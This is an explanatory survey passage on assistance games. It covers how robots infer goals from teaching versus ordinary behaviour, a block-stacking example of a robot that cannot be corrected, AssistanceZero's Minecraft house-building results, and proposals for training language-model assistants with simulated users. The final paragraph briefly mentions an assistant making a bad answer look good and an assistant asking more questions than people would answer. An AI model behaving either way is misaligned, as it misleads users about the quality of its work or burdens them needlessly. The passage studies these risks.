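A robot that misjudges whether a person is teaching infers either too little from a lesson or too much from ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan proved that the second error is at least as bad as the first in any game where both players share the reward. The proof assumes that a robot expecting ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person. It also assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, so with an ordinary person, the robot expecting ordinary behaviour does at least as well as the one expecting a lesson.

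They then tested both robots on recorded demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted points. In half the conditions, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they were also told that a learner would watch. As the proof predicts, treating ordinary behaviour as teaching was a worse mistake than treating teaching as ordinary behaviour. More surprisingly, the robot designed for ordinary behaviour did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

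Part of the reason is that people teach inconsistently. The model of teaching was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. A mixed model predicted these people much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences about the reward.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue the opposite, because a robot that expects ordinary behaviour can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%. If the person puts a block at the side, the probability rises only to one third, because people who want B do that half the time, so the robot adds a block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top, the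 robot adds one at the side, which also completes B, so a person who wants A cannot get it with either move.

A robot that expects a lesson treats a block at the side as a signal for A, since someone who wanted B could have signalled it by starting with the top. It can build either shape, whatever its prior. If people want A 20% of the time, the robots build the wrong shape this often:

| What the robot expects | People who are not teaching | People who are teaching |
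|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 20% | 20% |
| A lesson | 40% | 0% |

The choice depends on whether the robot can find out which kind of person it is working with. Lazarski and Fisac's guarantee also requires that every goal have its own signal and that the person lose nothing by signalling, but in most real tasks teaching takes some extra time.

### Assistance in larger tasks

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If all of them were equally likely, identifying one would take over 1,300 yes/no answers. The assistant watched the person build, without asking questions, and used what it had learned about houses in general. It started with work such as digging foundations,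 which requires little knowledge of the final design.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure to plan with those predictions.

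The team also had to choose a model of the person to train with. Simulated builders trained to maximise reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A model that only imitated people finished 9%. The best choice combined imitation with planning and finished 26%. The imitation part was trained on just 18 recorded sessions with five people.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated person | Helpfulness rated by real people, from 1 to 5 |
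|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the participant removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

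These results are good evidence that a system can help with a complex goal long before it knows the whole goal. But a misplaced block is easy to remove, and the reward in training was an exact count of correct and incorrect changes, which is rarely available for goals outside a game.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated games in which the person's preference can change from round to round and the assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. With their algorithms, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee also requires the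 person to follow an algorithm, so it doesn't show how well an assistant would do with people who don't follow one.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about the task, and less reason to make a bad answer look good, because the judge would know the real goal. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that the simulated users in such training may react differently from real ones. A simulated user who never loses patience, for example, could teach an assistant to ask more questions than most people would answer.
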